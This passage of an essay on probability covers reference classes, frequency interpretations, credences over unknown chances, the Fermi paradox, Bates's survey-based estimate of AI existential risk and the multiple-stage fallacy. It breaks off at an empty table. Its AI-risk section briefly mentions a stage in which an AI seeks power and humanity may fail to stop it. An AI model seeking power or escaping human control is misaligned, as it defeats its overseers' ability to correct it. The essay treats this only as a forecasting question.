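Someone who uses credences could also adopt the presumption, but its justification is open to doubt. The theorem is about subsets chosen without regard to what they contain, and people do not choose the premises of an argument that way. Pollock conceded that a similar principle, which sets the proportion of Gs that are F at one half when nothing else is known, almost never applies to cases of interest. People usually ask how common F is among the Gs only when they suspect a connection. The premises of an argument tend to be about the same town or the same technology, so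 they are likely to be connected too. If the owner of the six locks had never heard of the locksmith, she would have arrived at 1.6% by using the presumption, when the figure allowing for the locksmith was 26.6%.

### The choice of a reference class

Direct inference also requires choosing a class, which raises the reference class problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who wants to know his probability of living to 80. He belongs to the classes of males, non-smokers, and philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname, and the share of people who reach 80 presumably differs among these classes. He has one probability as a male and another as a non-smoker, but apparently no probability independent of a class.

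Broad (1937), reviewing von Mises's work, discussed a Mr Smith who had just turned 40. Von Mises held that it is meaningless to ask for the probability that this one man will reach 41. He argued that Smith is an English man, an English human being and a European human being, that survival rates differ among these groups, and that there is no reason to prefer one of them. Broad answered that if a probability is by definition a frequency in a class, then Smith on his own does not have one, however many classes he belongs to. Von Mises's argument instead raises a difficulty for people who, like Reichenbach, do want to assign Smith a probability, since they have to choose among the classes.

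Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics, which is roughly how insurers set their rates. Narrower classes have fewer members, which makes reliable statistics harder to get. The narrowest class that contains the resident's levee has only that levee in it, and its frequency of weakness is 0 or 1. The rule also gives no answer when the levee belongs to two classes and neither contains the other. Suppose 80% of old levees are weak and 70% of levees that seep are weak, and the resident's levee is old and seeps. The probability calculus allows any figure from 0 to 1 for old levees that seep, and Pollock complained that the standard theories of direct inference draw no conclusion in such cases.

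His own theory does give an estimate. Let r and s be the frequencies of weakness in the two classes and a the frequency among levees in general. The expected frequency among levees that belong to both classes is

rs(1 − a) / [rs(1 − a) + a(1 − r)(1 − s)].

If half of all levees are weak, this is 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.03), or about 0.9. The result is higher than either 0.8 or 0.7 because age and seepage are each evidence of weakness, and the levee has both. Pollock's example was a patient who tests positive for a rare disease on two unrelated tests. The estimate again assumes independence by default, here between the two signs among weak levees and among sound ones. If levees seep only because they are old, seepage adds no evidence and the figure should stay at 0.8.

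A person who works with credences has a version of the same problem. Her credence that the levee is weak, given only that it is old, can differ from her credence given only that it seeps. She at least knows which condition to use, since her credence should reflect everything she has noticed about the levee. But the probability axioms do not determine what that credence should be, and if she uses statistics to set it, she still has to choose a reference class.

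### Events that happen only once

*“Mises redux” — Redux* (Hájek 1996) gives fifteen arguments against identifying probabilities with frequencies in finite classes. Some of the main ones, also in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, concern cases where the theory gives the wrong result. A coin that is never tossed would have no probability of landing heads, although an unmeasured coin still has a diameter. A coin tossed once would have a probability of 0 or 1. Any coin tossed an odd number of times would be biased by definition. Longer runs don't fully solve the problem, since a fair coin tossed a million times has only about a 1 in 1,250 chance of landing heads exactly half the time.

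Other events cannot be repeated, such as the 2020 US presidential election or the assassination of John F. Kennedy. It seems natural to give some of them probabilities between 0 and 1, but a frequency in a class with one member can only be 0 or 1. The theory also produces probabilities where there seem to be none. Hájek belongs to a class consisting of himself, the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle in Santa Monica and Mount Everest. Half of these are less than seven feet tall, but it would be odd to say that his probability of being less than seven feet tall is one half.

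Replacing actual frequencies with the limit of an infinite sequence avoids some of these results but creates serious problems of its own. The sequence is nearly always imaginary, since a coin would wear out long before anyone could toss it infinitely often, and it is unclear whether there is any fact about how those tosses would have gone. The limit also depends on the order of the results. Half of the whole numbers are even when counted in the usual order, but only a quarter are in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4 and so on. The worst problem for anyone who wants numbers based on evidence is that we can't learn anything for certain about the limit from a finite set of observations. Von Mises's ban also goes further than he acknowledged, because if probabilities exist only in infinite collectives, "probability of death" has no meaning for a million people either.

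Some of these objections have replies. Pollock counts possible cases, so a coin tossed only once can still be fair. The philosopher David Lewis held that chances come from the laws in the simplest and most informative theory that fits the history of the world. A unique atom can then have a chance of decaying because a law covers it along with many other kinds of atom. An engineer could treat the levee similarly, using a model of how soil behaves under pressure, tested on other structures, to estimate how often banks made of such soil would fail, even if nobody had built another levee like it. Lewis's approach helps less with the council's vote, because no well-tested law covers it.

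Ramsey had reported two forms of the frequency view, one that defines partial belief by frequencies and one that requires only that partial belief be based on them. Hájek's objections, which are also aimed at a definition, damage the first form far more than the second. Hájek himself accepts that frequencies are evidence for probabilities, though not conclusive evidence. Ramsey went further and thought that if someone tends to infer from a toadstool's yellow color that it is unwholesome, the best degree of belief for that habit is generally the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Later writers developed this into the idea of calibration, which is agreement between the probability given to statements and the share of them that prove true.

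Under the weaker demand, the resident still has no probability that the council will fail to act. But someone buying a house in the town has to decide how much to pay, which depends partly on whether the council will act. Even if the buyer refuses to name a probability, any price they accept will suit some probabilities of inaction better than others. A supporter of the demand can reply that the price shows only what the buyer is prepared to do, and gives nobody else a reason to trust a probability inferred from it.

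### Replacing partial belief with belief about probability

If the resident finds a satisfactory restatement for every premise, she might say that she has no partial beliefs about the levee. She would say she fully believes that nine in ten such levees are weak, just as she believes that the river flows south. Edgington calls someone who holds this view an "absolutist" about belief and argues that the view is untenable.

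In one of her examples, a person needs stamps in a hurry and there are two shops, equally far away in opposite directions. The wait is longer at shop A more often than not, so the person goes to shop B. This person thinks it more likely than not that shop B will be quicker today, but does not believe that it will be. If people could only believe, disbelieve or do neither, the choice would be hard to explain, since "neither" covers this person's attitude to both shops. Similarly, a patient has a good reason to take the only known treatment for a disease when it works 40% of the time, even without believing that it will work.

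An absolutist would say that the shopper does fully believe that shop B will probably be quicker. Edgington replies by asking what "probably" means here. It cannot mean "usually", because someone can believe that shop B is usually quicker but be sure that it will be slower today, perhaps because she has seen a coach party go in. She would then go to shop A. Someone acts on a frequency only if she expects the present case to follow the pattern, and she can expect this more or less strongly.

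The absolutist can instead appeal to beliefs about chance. Edgington accepts that chances exist, and that believing a coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads could explain the same behaviour as believing to degree 0.5 that it will. But people can be uncertain about almost any proposition, and most propositions do not describe the outcome of a chance process. Even when one does, the process may already be over. Once a coin has landed, its earlier chance of heads does not explain how someone who glimpsed it will bet. The same problem arises for the resident's levee.

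Edgington's most general argument is a regress. Whatever "it is probable that the levee is weak" means, the resident can be unsure whether it is true. She may be only 0.8 sure that nine in ten such levees are weak. To restate the 0.8 as a frequency, she needs another reference class, such as surveys of this kind, four in five of which are accurate. She can be unsure of that figure too. In practice she will stop somewhere, and then she must either treat a statistical claim she is unsure of as certain or keep a degree of belief that she has not restated.

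The regress counts against the absolutist, who wants to do without partial belief. It has less force against someone who keeps partial beliefs and asks only that they be based on good statistics. That person can have a credence of 0.8 in a survey's result and still prefer relying on it to guessing.

### Probability in the content of a belief

In *Belief about Probability*, Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024) defend a view that looks like the absolutist's but interprets probability differently. On the traditional account, the resident's 0.9 is the strength of an attitude whose content is just "the levee is weak". On their account, she has an ordinary belief that there is a 0.9 chance that the levee is weak, so the number is part of what she believes. They use "chance" in its everyday sense, for evidential probability, which is how strongly a body of evidence supports a proposition.

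Buchanan and Dogramaci distinguish evidential probability from objective probability with an example about coins. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether the next toss will use a coin with two heads or one with two tails. The objective probability that the next toss lands heads is then 0 or 1, but the evidential probability is one half for a person who knows the arrangement and not the result of the first toss. A frequentist could account for this by counting many repetitions of the arrangement. That is harder in their example of Fred, who has a credence of one half in Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, because there is no obvious class of similar conjectures to count. Fred knows that the objective probability of a mathematical claim is 0 or 1. According to Buchanan and Dogramaci, he believes that the conjecture's evidential probability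 is one half. A number can therefore be part of what someone believes even when the belief is not about frequencies.

Evidential probability depends on evidence, which raises the question of whose. Suppose the resident thinks the chance that the levee is weak is 0.9, while an engineer who has drilled into it thinks it is 0.2. If each belief were about the believer's own evidence, both could be true and the two would not be disagreeing. Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that the truth of such a belief depends on evidence, although the belief is not about evidence. They compare it with two children in different time zones who both believe it is noon. Because of the time zones, only one child is right, but neither is thinking about time zones. People should judge claims about evidential probability by their own evidence. If the resident sees the engineer's results, she should call her earlier belief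 false, even if it was reasonable when she formed it.

The way people speak gives the view some support. When someone says "there's a 90% chance of rain", a listener who trusts the speaker believes what was said. Nobody asserts "it will rain" to degree 0.9, so it seems that the number must be part of what is asserted, and therefore of what is believed. The view also explains, without appealing to bets, why credences should obey the probability axioms. If the resident has credence 0.9 that the levee is weak and 0.2 that it is sound, she holds two beliefs that cannot both be true, which is the usual explanation of why inconsistent beliefs are irrational.

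Titelbaum objected that children can be more or less confident before they have any concept of probability. Buchanan and Dogramaci accept that having a credence requires some concept of chance, though not of evidence, and think this requirement is as demanding as it should be. A defender of the traditional account can reasonably want more argument. When a small child hesitates over which of two boxes holds a toy, it is easier to describe the child as unsure than as having a belief about chance.

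Buchanan and Dogramaci's treatment of uncertainty about probabilities also offers a way out of Edgington's regress. In one of their examples, a meteorologist knows that her data make rain either very likely or very unlikely, but she has taken a drug that stops her from interpreting them. She has a credence of one half in rain. They say that she is unsure of the probability of rain given her data, but believes outright that its probability given everything she knows, including the fact about the drug, is one half. On this view, her doubt about one probability is a belief about another, so she never needs a partial belief in the traditional sense. But this works only if total evidence supports definite probabilities, and Ramsey said that he could not perceive relations of this kind when an earlier generation of philosophers proposed them. The coin example makes them plausible where the possibilities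 are symmetrical, but evidence about the council has no such symmetry. Buchanan and Dogramaci allow that in some cases there is no precise evidential probability.

The resident can keep all her calculations if she adopts this view, because evidential probabilities obey the same axioms, but she has to be careful when applying ordinary logic to sentences that contain them. In the earlier table of cases, if the levee is weak, the probability of flooding is 0.588, and if it is sound, the probability is 0.28. Since the levee is either weak or sound, she might conclude that the probability of flooding is either 0.588 or 0.28. That conclusion is correct if these numbers are chances, and she just doesn't know which chance the town faces. But it is false if they are evidential probabilities, because her evidence leaves the levee's condition open and the probability of flooding is 0.9 × 0.588 + 0.1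 × 0.28, or about 0.56. Buchanan and Dogramaci explain the failure by treating each "if" sentence as a belief held on a supposition, which is a conditional credence, and conditional credences have to be weighted before they are combined.

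## Credences about unknown chances

A forecaster can combine the two approaches by agreeing that every premise needs an underlying frequency or chance, admitting that she doesn't know its value, and spreading her credence over the possible values.

The resident could do this for the flood premise. Her 0.8 assumes that floods above the design height come in about one year in 19. If the river records are short, she might instead think it equally likely that such floods come in one year in 10 or one year in 100. The probability of at least one flood in 30 years is then either 0.96 or 0.26, so her credence should be their average, 0.61. Averaging the yearly frequencies first would wrongly give her 0.82, because their average is 5.5%, slightly more than one in 19.

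### Probability of frequency

Engineers developed this approach while working on nuclear reactors. A review committee criticized the 1975 Reactor Safety Study mainly over the uncertainty in its results. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed a way to express such uncertainty. They thought both sides in the old dispute about probability were right but used one word for two ideas. They used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a degree of belief.

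Frequencies still give the probability scale its meaning. If a blindfolded person draws from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, everyone has some degree of confidence that the number will be 632 or lower. Kaplan and Garrick call that degree 0.632. Someone can then say she is 0.632 confident that a horse will win, and other people will know what she means even though the race will happen only once.

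One can ask two things about a coin: how probable heads is on the next toss, and what share of the next 10,000 tosses will be heads. An answer to the second takes the form of a curve, which shows how probable each possible frequency is. Kaplan and Garrick called this format "probability of frequency". If φ is a possible frequency of heads and p(φ) is the height of the curve there, the answer about the next toss follows from the curve:

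P(heads) = ∫ φ p(φ) dφ.

The probability of an outcome is the average of its possible frequencies, weighted by their probabilities. One cannot recover the distribution over those frequencies from the average, since a probability of 0.5 fits both a coin known to be fair and a coin about which one knows nothing.

The analyst imagines running a power plant for millions of years and counting how often its turbine shuts down unexpectedly. Nobody can do this, so the analyst draws a probability curve for the result. The analyst bases the initial curve on general engineering knowledge and the records of similar plants, then uses Bayes' theorem to update it with the plant's own record. Kaplan and Garrick even applied the method to accidents that nobody had thought of. No such accident has happened in all the years that plants have been running, which is evidence that these accidents are rare.

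Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recommended a plain probability for "one shot" situations, such as a mission to Mars, and probability of frequency for situations that repeat, or that one can at least imagine repeating.

### From a spread of chances to one credence

To get from chances to credences, one needs a principle that connects them. The usual one is David Lewis's Principal Principle, which Buchanan and Dogramaci also use to help explain evidential probability. In a basic form, it states that

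P(A | the chance of A is n) = n.

Their coin has either two heads or two tails, so its chance of heads is either 1 or 0, and the principle gives a credence in heads of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

Now suppose an outcome requires two steps. Let X be the unknown chance of the first, and Y the unknown chance of the second if the first happens. If the forecaster knew both, her credence in the outcome would be XY. Since she does not, she has to average XY over the values she thinks possible. Writing E for an average weighted by her credences, this gives

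P(both steps happen) = E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is the average of (X − E[X])(Y − E[Y]). It is positive if X tends to be high when Y is high, and zero if learning one chance would give her no information about the other. When it is zero, her credence is the product of the two average chances, so how unsure she is of each chance doesn't affect her credence, provided that the averages stay the same.

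If someone tosses the two-headed or two-tailed coin twice, the chance of heads is the same on both tosses. The product of the average chances is ¼ and the covariance is ¼, so the credence in two heads is ½. This is correct, because either both tosses land heads or neither does. For the locksmith's first two locks, the covariance is 0.16, so the same formula puts the burglar's probability of getting through both at 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. The chain rule gave the same figure, because its second factor is the average chance that the second lock fails, given that the first has failed.

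Two identical valves in a power plant raise the same problem. Suppose an engineer thinks that valves of this type fail on demand with a chance of either 0.001 or 0.019, and considers these equally likely. The engineer's probability that both valves fail should then be about 1.8 in 10,000, the average of the two squared chances. Squaring the average chance, 0.01, gives only 1 in 10,000, because it ignores the fact that if one valve has the higher chance, so does the other. The two figures differ even if the valves fail independently once their chance is known. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, calls this effect the "state-of-knowledge correlation" and covers it in its guidance on nuclear risk assessment.

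### The Fermi paradox

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between an argument that our galaxy should contain many civilizations and the lack of any sign of them. The argument usually relies on the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the share of habitable planets that develop life. Most of these factors are frequencies, but nobody knows their values. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor.

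They illustrated this with a simplified equation. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star has a civilization, and each factor is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the best guess for the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have about 100 civilizations on average, and the probability of it having none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if one draws the nine factors at random from their ranges, the galaxy is empty 21.45% of the time.

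The average number of civilizations is 100 in both calculations. The nine factors are uncorrelated, so the average of their product is the product of their averages, and the credence that any particular star has a civilization is still one in a billion. But the two calculations give different credences that *none* of the 100 billion stars has one. All the stars share the same unknown factors, so a few low values can leave the whole galaxy without a civilization. Similarly, a million tosses of the two-headed or two-tailed coin would produce 500,000 heads on average, but the credence that they would produce none is ½.

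In general, if each of n trials has the same unknown chance X, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − X)ⁿ. This probability rises quickly when X is small and then levels off near 1, so an increase in X raises it less than an equal decrease lowers it. Putting the average of X into the formula therefore overestimates the probability, as it did for the resident's 30 years of floods.

Sandberg and colleagues applied the idea to the real equation in two ways. First, they collected published estimates of each factor, picked one per factor at random, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The results averaged 53 million civilizations, but 30% were below 1. Second, they used their own judgment of how uncertain each factor is, which gave an average of 27 million, with 52% of the probability below 1. Most of this came from the origin of life, where they thought the uncertainty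 covered at least 200 orders of magnitude. They treated the factors as uncorrelated, but the two kinds of correlation they tested had only a modest effect.

### "Dissolving" AI risk

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Alex Bates (2022) applied the random-mixing method to the probability that an out-of-control AI causes an existential catastrophe, given that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas. The essay was an entry in a contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund, which put this probability at about 15% and said that an estimate of 3% would greatly change its plans.

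Bates surveyed 42 readers of online forums about AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. All the respondents gave a probability for each of six stages, adapted from Carlsmith's argument, that must all happen for the catastrophe to occur. The average answers ranged from 57% to 97%, and their product was 18.7%. When Bates asked for the overall probability directly, the average was 23.2%. Among the 14 self-described experts, the product was 29.6% and the average direct answer was 39.1%.

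Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a random answer for each of the six stages, usually from several different respondents, and multiplied the answers together. About half the results were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or more. Bates gave 1.6% as the best estimate of the risk and concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is under 3%.

Low results are common because high answers cannot make up for a low one. If four stages are at 60% and a fifth is at 10%, the product is 1.3%, and a sixth stage at 100% would not raise it. Bates gives a smaller example with two stages, each equally likely to have a chance of 3% or 33%. Three of the four combinations give a risk below 1%, although the average risk is 3.2%.

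The 1.6% is a different kind of average, the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, one converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean of the same simulations was 9.6%. In the comments on the essay, Bates also gave results for other ways of combining the answers:

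| How the answers are combined | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average each stage, then multiply | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| Mix respondents' answers at random | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Multiply each respondent's own answers, then average | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Someone who took the simulated worlds as equally likely should have a credence of 9.6% in catastrophe, because her credence in a single event should be the arithmetic mean of its possible chances. One reader showed that her credence could not be 1.6%, because the 7.6% of simulations with a risk above 35% alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, to the mean.

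The table also shows that the estimate fell from 18.7% to 1.6% because the geometric mean of odds was applied at a different point in the calculation, not because of uncertainty about the stages. The simulations picked each stage's answer independently, so the covariances were close to zero and the arithmetic mean of the results stayed just under 10%, the same as the product of the stage averages. Bates got the starting figure of 18.7% only by taking the geometric mean of odds for each stage, which gives great weight to answers close to 100%. Taking it over the simulated results instead gives great weight to results close to 0.

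The survey differs from the Fermi paradox mainly in that it asked about a single event, so the spread matters only through the covariances. Sandberg and colleagues wanted the probability that an event happens at least once in billions of trials with the same unknown chance, and that probability depends heavily on the spread.

The covariances mattered in the survey. Keeping each respondent's answers together gave an arithmetic mean of 17.3%, while averaging the stages separately gave 9.7%. Missing answers may explain some of the difference, but most of it probably arises because people who were pessimistic about one stage tended to be pessimistic about others. Mixing their answers at random removes this pattern. Bates acknowledged that the method works badly when stages are correlated, but thought an error of about half was tolerable when the risk is uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

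The 1.6% also depended heavily on a few extreme answers. When Bates removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers at each stage, the figure rose to about 7%. The simulations covered only uncertainty about the model's numbers. Guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, separates this from uncertainty about whether a model is right and whether it is complete. Bates made one quick check of the model's structure by merging some stages, but left a fuller study for another essay.

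### Aida and Bjorn

One critic of the essay invented two forecasters to show how much the method of combining answers can matter. Aida gives each of the six stages a probability of 10%, and Bjorn gives each one 99%. Aida's overall probability of catastrophe is therefore one in a million, and Bjorn's is 94%. Someone who trusts them equally could combine their views in three ways.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
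|---|---|---|
| Average their overall probabilities | (0.000001 + 0.941) / 2 | 47% |
| Average each stage, then multiply | 0.545⁶ | 2.6% |
| Take the geometric mean of their overall odds | √(0.000001 × 16.1) | 0.4% |

The 47% is right for someone who thinks either Aida or Bjorn has all six chances right, but has no idea which. That would make sense if Aida and Bjorn disagreed about something that affects every stage, such as how capable the first AGI will be. If Bjorn turned out to be wrong about the first stage, this person would stop trusting him about the rest.

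The 2.6% is correct for someone who thinks that each of them is equally likely to be right about any given stage, independently of the other stages. Aida would then usually be right about two to four of the stages, each of which would cut the probability by a factor of ten. Bates's simulations treated the 42 respondents this way.

The 0.4% is a compromise between two forecasts, not an average over possible chances. It lies halfway between the forecasts when distance is measured by ratios of odds. There is a case for this method when experts have looked at similar evidence and each has reached a considered overall view. Its supporters point to two large comparisons of forecasting records in which it did better than the arithmetic mean and the median. Bates thought it a sensible default for the survey too, but accepted that the arithmetic mean was also defensible.

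Taking the geometric mean of the odds can lead to bad decisions when the probabilities being averaged are possible values of an unknown chance. Suppose a player wins if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other has either a 2% or a 98% chance of heads, which the player considers equally likely. The chance of winning is then either 1% or 49%, so the player's credence in winning should be 25%. A bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss would gain $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a credence of only about 9%, and a player who relied on it would refuse the bet.

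The geometric mean is also very sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities. If Aida lowered each of her six figures from 10% to 1%, her overall probability would fall from one in a million to one in a trillion. The average of her forecast and Bjorn's would still be 47%, but the geometric mean would drop from 0.4% to 0.0004%. Someone deciding how much to spend on safety has little reason to care about that change, because either way nearly all the expected harm comes from the possibility that Bjorn is right.

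### Whether AI risk has a chance to be unsure of

Another critic objected that probabilities of probabilities add nothing, because they always reduce to a single probability. If someone is 40% confident that a candidate has a 70% probability of winning, and 60% confident that the probability is 45%, she should be 55% confident that the candidate will win.

Bates answered with the example of a house. An estate agent warns a buyer that the house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year because of faulty wiring in the area. A builder then explains that the chance is 50% for any house wired by a man called Smith and 1% for any other. The buyer's credence in a fire may still be about 10%, but no house has a 10% risk. She should sell or rewire the house if Smith worked on it, and do almost nothing otherwise. Bates concluded that she needs to know more than the average chance.

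Another reply was that AI risk may not resemble the house. It makes sense to have credences about a coin's unknown bias because tossing a coin is a random process, and a chance normally requires one. Without such a process, the facts about Smith are just more evidence about whether the house will burn. The buyer should use them to revise her credence in a fire, and she has no second level of probability to be unsure about.

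We can answer this objection for the house, because Smith wired many houses and somebody could count how many burned. It is harder to say what to count for AI. Kaplan and Garrick allow imaginary repetitions, so a forecaster might imagine history starting again from today many times, but she would have to decide what stays the same each time. If the difficulty of aligning AI is a fixed fact, like the state of the levee, it is the same in every repetition, and she is unsure which kind of repeated history we are in. If she also fixes every decision that developers will make, the frequency of catastrophe may be 0 or 1. An advanced AI's first release looks more like Kaplan's mission to Mars, for which he recommended a plain probability.

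Specialists in natural disasters have had a similar argument. *On probability in risk analysis of natural disasters* examines Åknes in Norway, where up to 100 million cubic metres of rock could slide and endanger the tourist site of Geiranger. It rejects the frequency interpretation for events like this, about which there is little data.

Even if AI risk does involve chances, the survey could not show how they are spread. Two respondents could both answer 50% for different reasons. One might believe that the outcome depends on something like the toss of a fair coin in 2040. The other might think it equally likely that alignment is very easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk. The survey would record the same number for both. The spread in Bates's simulations comes from differences of opinion among 42 people, each of whom may already have averaged over several possible chances.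 Bates accepted that the result described what the respondents believe, and that it would be wrong to the extent that they are collectively wrong about AI.

The claim that we probably live in a low-risk world is therefore weaker than it sounds. A 10% credence in catastrophe is compatible with equal credences in chances of 9.9% and 10.1%, with equal credences in chances of 1% and 19%, or with a 10% credence in a chance of 99.1% and a 90% credence in a chance of 0.1%. We would very probably live in a low-risk world in the last case, but not in the first. A forecaster who makes this claim has to explain what differs between the worlds and why she spreads her credence over them as she does.

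### What the spread is useful for

When a forecaster can explain this, the spread helps in deciding what to investigate. In the house example, suppose the buyer is 0.18 confident that Smith did the wiring, which makes the risk of a fire this year about 10%. A fire would cost her $200,000. Rewiring costs $30,000 and lowers the risk to 1%.

If she cannot find out who did the wiring, her best choice is to leave it alone, at an expected cost of about $19,600. If she can find out, she will rewire the house only if Smith did the work, and her expected cost is 0.18 × $32,000 + 0.82 × $2,000, or $7,400. The $32,000 and $2,000 both include the remaining 1% risk of a fire. She should therefore be willing to pay up to about $12,000 to learn who wired the house. If every house in the area had a 10% chance of catching fire, this information would be worth nothing.

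Bates used the simulations similarly, comparing those with a risk below 3% to those with a risk above 35%. Apart from a stage about people deliberately using AI to cause a catastrophe, the stage that best separated the two groups was whether humanity could stop an AI that had begun to seek power. The experts' average also differed most from the average of all respondents at this stage, at 76% compared with 57%. Bates recommended funding research on it. The result shows where the respondents' disagreements affect the total most. That is a reasonable place to start, but a funder also needs to know whether research could settle the question.

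A funder who wants to reduce the risk needs to know what causes the spread, which can't be determined from the survey answers alone. Suppose a quarter of experts think that building a safe AGI is easy and the rest think it almost impossible. If they disagree about a fixed technical fact, safety work may do little good whichever side is right. But if they disagree about whether AGI will be available only to careful companies or to everyone, restricting access could lower the risk from the high estimate to the low one.

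The spread also determines how new evidence should change a credence. One toss that lands heads raises the credence in heads on the next toss from ½ to 1 if the coin is known to have either two heads or two tails, but leaves it at ½ if the coin is known to be fair. When Sandberg and colleagues took into account that nobody has seen signs of other civilizations, the effect was largest on the factor they were least sure of. Their median for the share of habitable planets with life fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on the kind of search, while their median for how long civilizations last fell by a factor of about two at most. They concluded that the lack of such signs is only weak evidence that humanity will soon die out.

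The calculation from the Fermi paradox could apply directly to AI if many systems shared one unknown chance of causing a catastrophe, but Bates's model includes only one AGI. Suppose there are 100 systems, each with a known and independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The probability of at least one catastrophe is then 63%. If a forecaster is instead 90% confident that such systems are perfectly safe and 10% confident that each has a 10% chance, her credence that any particular system will cause a catastrophe is still 1%, but her credence that at least one will is only 10%.

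## Whether splitting a forecast into stages distorts it

The chain rule gives the right probability for a series of steps if every factor is right. But forecasters usually have to estimate the factors by judgment, and dividing an event into steps may change their estimates. Critics of the practice think it can make almost anything look unlikely, and their standard example comes from American politics.

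In August 2015 Nate Silver, the editor of the data journalism site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages Trump had to survive: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the thinning of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame at the party convention. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance in each, and 0.5 to the sixth power is about 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures then implied a chance of at most 25%, but bettors on prediction markets put it at about 74%. Trump won the nomination.

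Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so the result alone doesn't show that the forecast was unreasonable, but Silver decided that it was. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reported that he admitted the early forecasts had not come from a statistical model, and *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes him as saying that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate.

One can get a figure like that from the six to eight earlier candidates whom Silver compared with Trump, all of whom lost. Someone who starts by treating every chance of success from 0 to 1 as equally likely should, after n failures and no successes, give the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) probability of success, which is 12.5% after six failures and 10% after eight. In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, the election forecaster Sam Wang (2016) doubted that such a number meant much. He thought it created an appearance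 of rigor, and that Silver would not have revised the forecast if Trump had lost. One of Wang's readers pointed out that with about 16 candidates in the race, Silver could just as well have started from an average chance of 1 in 16.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used Silver's forecast to illustrate the general mistake of listing stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying the probabilities to get a small number. He made three separate claims about why the number comes out too small.

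- People don't properly suppose that the earlier stages have succeeded when they judge the later ones.
- They treat stages as necessary when the outcome could come about without them.
- They avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so a long enough list of stages can make anything seem improbable.

Yudkowsky said he never reasoned this way and advised others not to. Critics have since raised the same objection to staged estimates of AI risk, including Carlsmith's.

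Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had failed to condition each stage on the earlier ones, picturing the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates instead of a Trump who had already won several states. Forecasters can make this mistake even when they know the rule, because it is hard to imagine how much their opinion would change after four surprises in a row.

Suppose a forecaster in August 2015 is 10% confident that Trump's support is solid, in which case he has a 0.95 chance at every stage, and 90% confident that it is soft, in which case he has a 0.45 chance at every stage. Each stage considered separately then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.5, which was Silver's figure. But the probability of passing all six is

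0.1 × 0.95⁶ + 0.9 × 0.45⁶ = 0.081,

or about 8%, five times the product of the separate figures. If Trump passes the first four stages, the forecaster should be 69% confident that his support is solid and give him a 68% chance of passing the last two. So the same 50% estimates are consistent with a starting forecast not far from the one Silver later preferred, and with a March forecast close to the market's.

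The gap between 25% and 74% probably overstates Silver's error. By March, traders in the markets knew how Trump had passed the four stages, what the polls showed and how many delegates he had. The 25% covered all the ways he might have passed those stages, including some that would have left him weak. But Silver was also slow to change his mind as the news came in. Morris (2016) reported in *Fortune* that Silver still gave Trump a 12% or 13% chance in early January. If the first two stages count as passed by then, Silver's original figures gave at most 6%, so he had in effect raised the chance of passing each of the four remaining stages from 50% to about 60%.

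Yudkowsky did not think optional stages played much part in Silver's forecast, but they may have mattered more than he thought. A candidate who arrives at the convention with a majority of the delegates doesn't have to contest the nomination there, and one who arrives without a majority can still win it. Suppose that Trump, having passed the first four stages, had a 50% chance of getting a majority, a 95% chance of the nomination if he got one and a 30% chance if he did not. His probability of being nominated would then be 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 62.5%. Treating the majority and the convention as two stages he had to pass, with a 50% chance at each, gives 25%.

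The third claim is harder to test on this case. Silver's six figures were all 50%, which looks like a default, but he may have had reasons for each. Yudkowsky argued that the right figures would have sounded rash. The market's 74% in March implied roughly a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and an 80% chance of then winning at the convention, and people who have read about overconfidence hesitate to write down such high numbers without a market to support them.

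### What happens to numbers near the middle

Psychologists have a model of how people's estimates drift towards the middle. In Costello and Watts (2016), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, people judge how probable an event is by recalling a sample of cases and counting those in which it happened, but they misread each case with some small probability d. If the true probability is P, their estimates average

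(1 − 2d)P + d.

With d = 0.05, an event with a probability of 0.95 gets an average estimate of 0.905, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets 0.059. The next table applies this formula to three invented forecasts. The third column shows the estimate when people judge the outcome as a whole. The fourth shows the estimate when they judge each part, with the correct suppositions, and combine the results by the correct rule.

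| Outcome | True probability | Judged as a whole | Calculated from judged parts |
|---|---|---|---|
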